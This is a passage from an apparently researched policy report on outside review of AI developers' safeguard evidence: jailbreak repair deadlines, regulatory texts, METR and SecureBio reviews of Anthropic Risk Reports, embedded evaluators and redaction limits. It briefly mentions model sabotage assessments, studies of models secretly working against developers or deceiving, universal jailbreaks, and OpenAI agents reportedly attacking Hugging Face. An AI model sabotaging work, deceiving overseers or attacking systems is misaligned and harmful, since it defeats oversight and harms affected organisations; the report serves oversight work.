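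AISI recommends that testing continue after release, but the tests help only if the developer acts on the results. A reviewer should therefore ask for a repair deadline and a log showing when the developer learned of each jailbreak and when the repair worked. Anthropic has admitted that its repairs took longer than it had hoped, and such a log would make that admission much more useful.

The developer should decide in advance what would lead it to restrict access. For example, it could promise to switch off high-risk dual-use help for unvetted users if a universal jailbreak still works seven days after discovery. Restricting a popular model costs money and annoys customers, so a company that sets the rule only after a jailbreak appears has a strong incentive to give itself more time.

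### Which official texts require evidence?

Few official texts call for this much. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called AI 800-1, is draft guidance from the US government's standards institute. Reviewers can use it to question a developer, but developers are not legally required to follow it. The table compares it with four other texts.

| Text | Legal force | Main demand |
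|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Voluntary | Measure and manage misuse risk |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary to sign, but one way to show compliance with the AI Act | Evidence, in a report to the EU's AI Office |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Law since January 2026 | Disclosure of methods and summaries of results |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure, much as in California |
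| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | An annual audit |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a safety case. Companies that sign it promise safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. For each model, they have to describe the limits of their safeguards and explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The Code sets no minimum for classifier recall or for the time it takes to jailbreak the model, so the AI Office has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

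In California, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, how it judges whether its mitigations are adequate and how it uses third parties. Before it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks, but a developer could comply by honestly describing a weak test.

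Annual audits could go further than disclosure, depending on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework can confirm that it ran a red-team test on time without assessing the testers' skill. For a misuse safety case, the auditor would also need to examine the requests, the testers' access and the results.

### What did reviewers make of Anthropic's Risk Reports?

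The most detailed outside review of a Risk Report under Anthropic's current policy is METR's review of the February 2026 report. METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. That claim doesn't concern misuse, but the review is useful here because a safety case for classifiers could contain the same kinds of mistake.

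METR saw unpublished material from Anthropic and agreed with its conclusion but not its argument. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had a small sample, coarse questions and a problematic framing, and because earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. A developer would make a similar error in a classifier test by counting a request that timed out as blocked. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it completely.

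METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. A reviewer of misuse safeguards might reason in the same way if a developer's own red-team test was poor but skilled outsiders then tried for months to break the system and failed. However, the developer would have been lucky, because it released the model before that evidence existed.

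METR recommended larger surveys with more precise answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. The review applies to Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not to Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic couldn't use it to support a claim about that stronger model.

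METR later reviewed two sections of the August report. It published its review of the section on misaligned models on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November.

SecureBio was the outside reviewer for the argument about chemical and biological weapons. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, SecureBio published a pilot review of the February report and was reviewing the weapons chapter of the August report in October. A reviewer of that chapter would examine Anthropic's claims about universal jailbreaks and repairs, along with the failure on the contractor platforms.

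Anthropic's policy now gives outsiders a more formal role. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, has rules on how Anthropic chooses reviewers, what access they get and what a review contains. In mid-August, The Next Web reported that the Trust had not requested a review.

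*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but points out that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. METR's review supports both points. METR could criticise the argument because it was written down, but few readers could have known without METR that one survey answer was missing.

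### Evaluators inside the companies

A reviewer who receives a finished report can question its evidence but may never learn what the developer left out. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in evaluators with access similar to employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to Anthropic's internal systems. According to Reuters, they have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access for other evaluators, and SecureBio is in the lowest.

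In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows the terms for some of the evaluators at both companies.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of staff who assess risk | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
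| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter | A narrowly defined investigation | Only with approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests of model behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site | Findings for OpenAI and the public |

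The other two organisations are METR, which will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire, which will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo's four months extend into 2027. Transluce's six weeks, described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, had probably not finished by early December.

None of this work at OpenAI is mainly about misuse classifiers. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. At Anthropic, SecureBio is reviewing the biological argument, but it has the least access and the weakest right to publish. The evaluators with the best access are therefore mostly studying other risks. Even METR's access at Anthropic wouldn't be enough for a full review of classifiers, because METR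 can't read customer data and so couldn't search live traffic for misuse that the classifiers missed. Anthropic would have to run the search itself or prepare anonymised examples.

Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than he had suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who has not been approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships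 with the evaluators.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short of the promise but welcomes it, because credible organisations will investigate important questions that nobody forced OpenAI to open up. The restriction on conversations is particularly damaging for a safety case, because employees may know that a test was easier than it looked or that a safeguard often fails. Apollo can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

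Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, such a dispute could discourage other employees from raising problems.

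### How much has to stay secret?

Developers have good reason to withhold their threat models and the exact wording of a classifier's policy, since disclosing the wording could make the classifier easier to evade. Reviewers accept some withholding. SecureBio withholds hazardous material from its own public reports, and AISI's process allows developers to keep sensitive details from some of the parties involved.

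Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks, though Anthropic later became more flexible. A technical detail can be both commercially valuable and important for judging a risk, so a broad right to remove trade secrets could let a company remove the evidence behind an unwelcome finding. SecureBio therefore allows developers to identify confidential business information but not to hide poor performance.

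The usual compromise is for reviewers to read the full case in confidence and publish their conclusions. METR (2026) did this with an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, reviewing both Anthropic's argument and the decision to remove parts from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can then learn whether the reviewer thinks the redacted information would change the conclusion without seeing it themselves.

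This works less well when the important evidence is confidential. In an earlier review, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to complete a checklist that would confirm the assumptions its assessment depended on, but METR couldn't publish the answers. Readers then have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer. That is an improvement if the reviewer is independent and competent, but readers still can't check the reasoning.

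Much of the information missing from the published classifier results would be of little use to an attacker. Knowing whether OpenAI tested its monitor on 300 examples or 3,000 wouldn't help anyone evade it, and neither would a confidence interval. A false positive rate broken down by profession would mainly interest the researchers the classifier blocks. Repair times could be more useful to an attacker, because they show how long a new jailbreak is likely to last. A developer could give reviewers the full log of repairs and publish only the median repair time.

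California's law lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. Under the EU Code, developers send the full model report to the AI Office and publish at most a summary. Both arrangements protect dangerous details, but someone other than the developer could still examine them.

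### How reliable are the reviewers?

A review can also create false confidence if the reviewers had too little time. The researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, at first had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

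A reviewer who tests misuse safeguards and reports "no jailbreak found" should also report the hours spent and the testers' skill and access, because a short test can miss a jailbreak. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes an average of 100 hours to find, at a constant rate of discovery. One tester working six eight-hour days would have a 62% chance of finding nothing. For four testers working separately over the same six days, the chance would be 15%.

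More time doesn't solve every problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is hard to learn much from evaluations beyond the particular settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, added that results vary more when evaluators test whole systems rather than a single model. Safeguard reviews have to cover whole systems, so they face the same problem.

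Reviewers' financial ties to AI companies are another weakness. METR's *Featured Research* says METR takes no compensation for this work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover its costs and discloses this. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, raises more concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. An open letter from evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

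Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access, and one that publishes a harsh review might not be invited to evaluate the next model. A right to publish reduces this pressure, because readers can see when a developer stops using a critical reviewer. At its current level of access, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. If no review of the weapons chapter appears, readers won't be able to tell whether SecureBio found a serious problem, is still working, or couldn't agree with Anthropic on redactions.

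The published terms also give these evaluators no power to stop a release. If METR or SecureBio concluded that a safety case was inadequate, Anthropic could publish a reply and release the model anyway. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, but it can act on a weak safety case only if somebody has examined the evidence closely enough to notice the weakness. Outside reviewers could do this if they were free to share their findings with the Commission, including the parts the public can't see.
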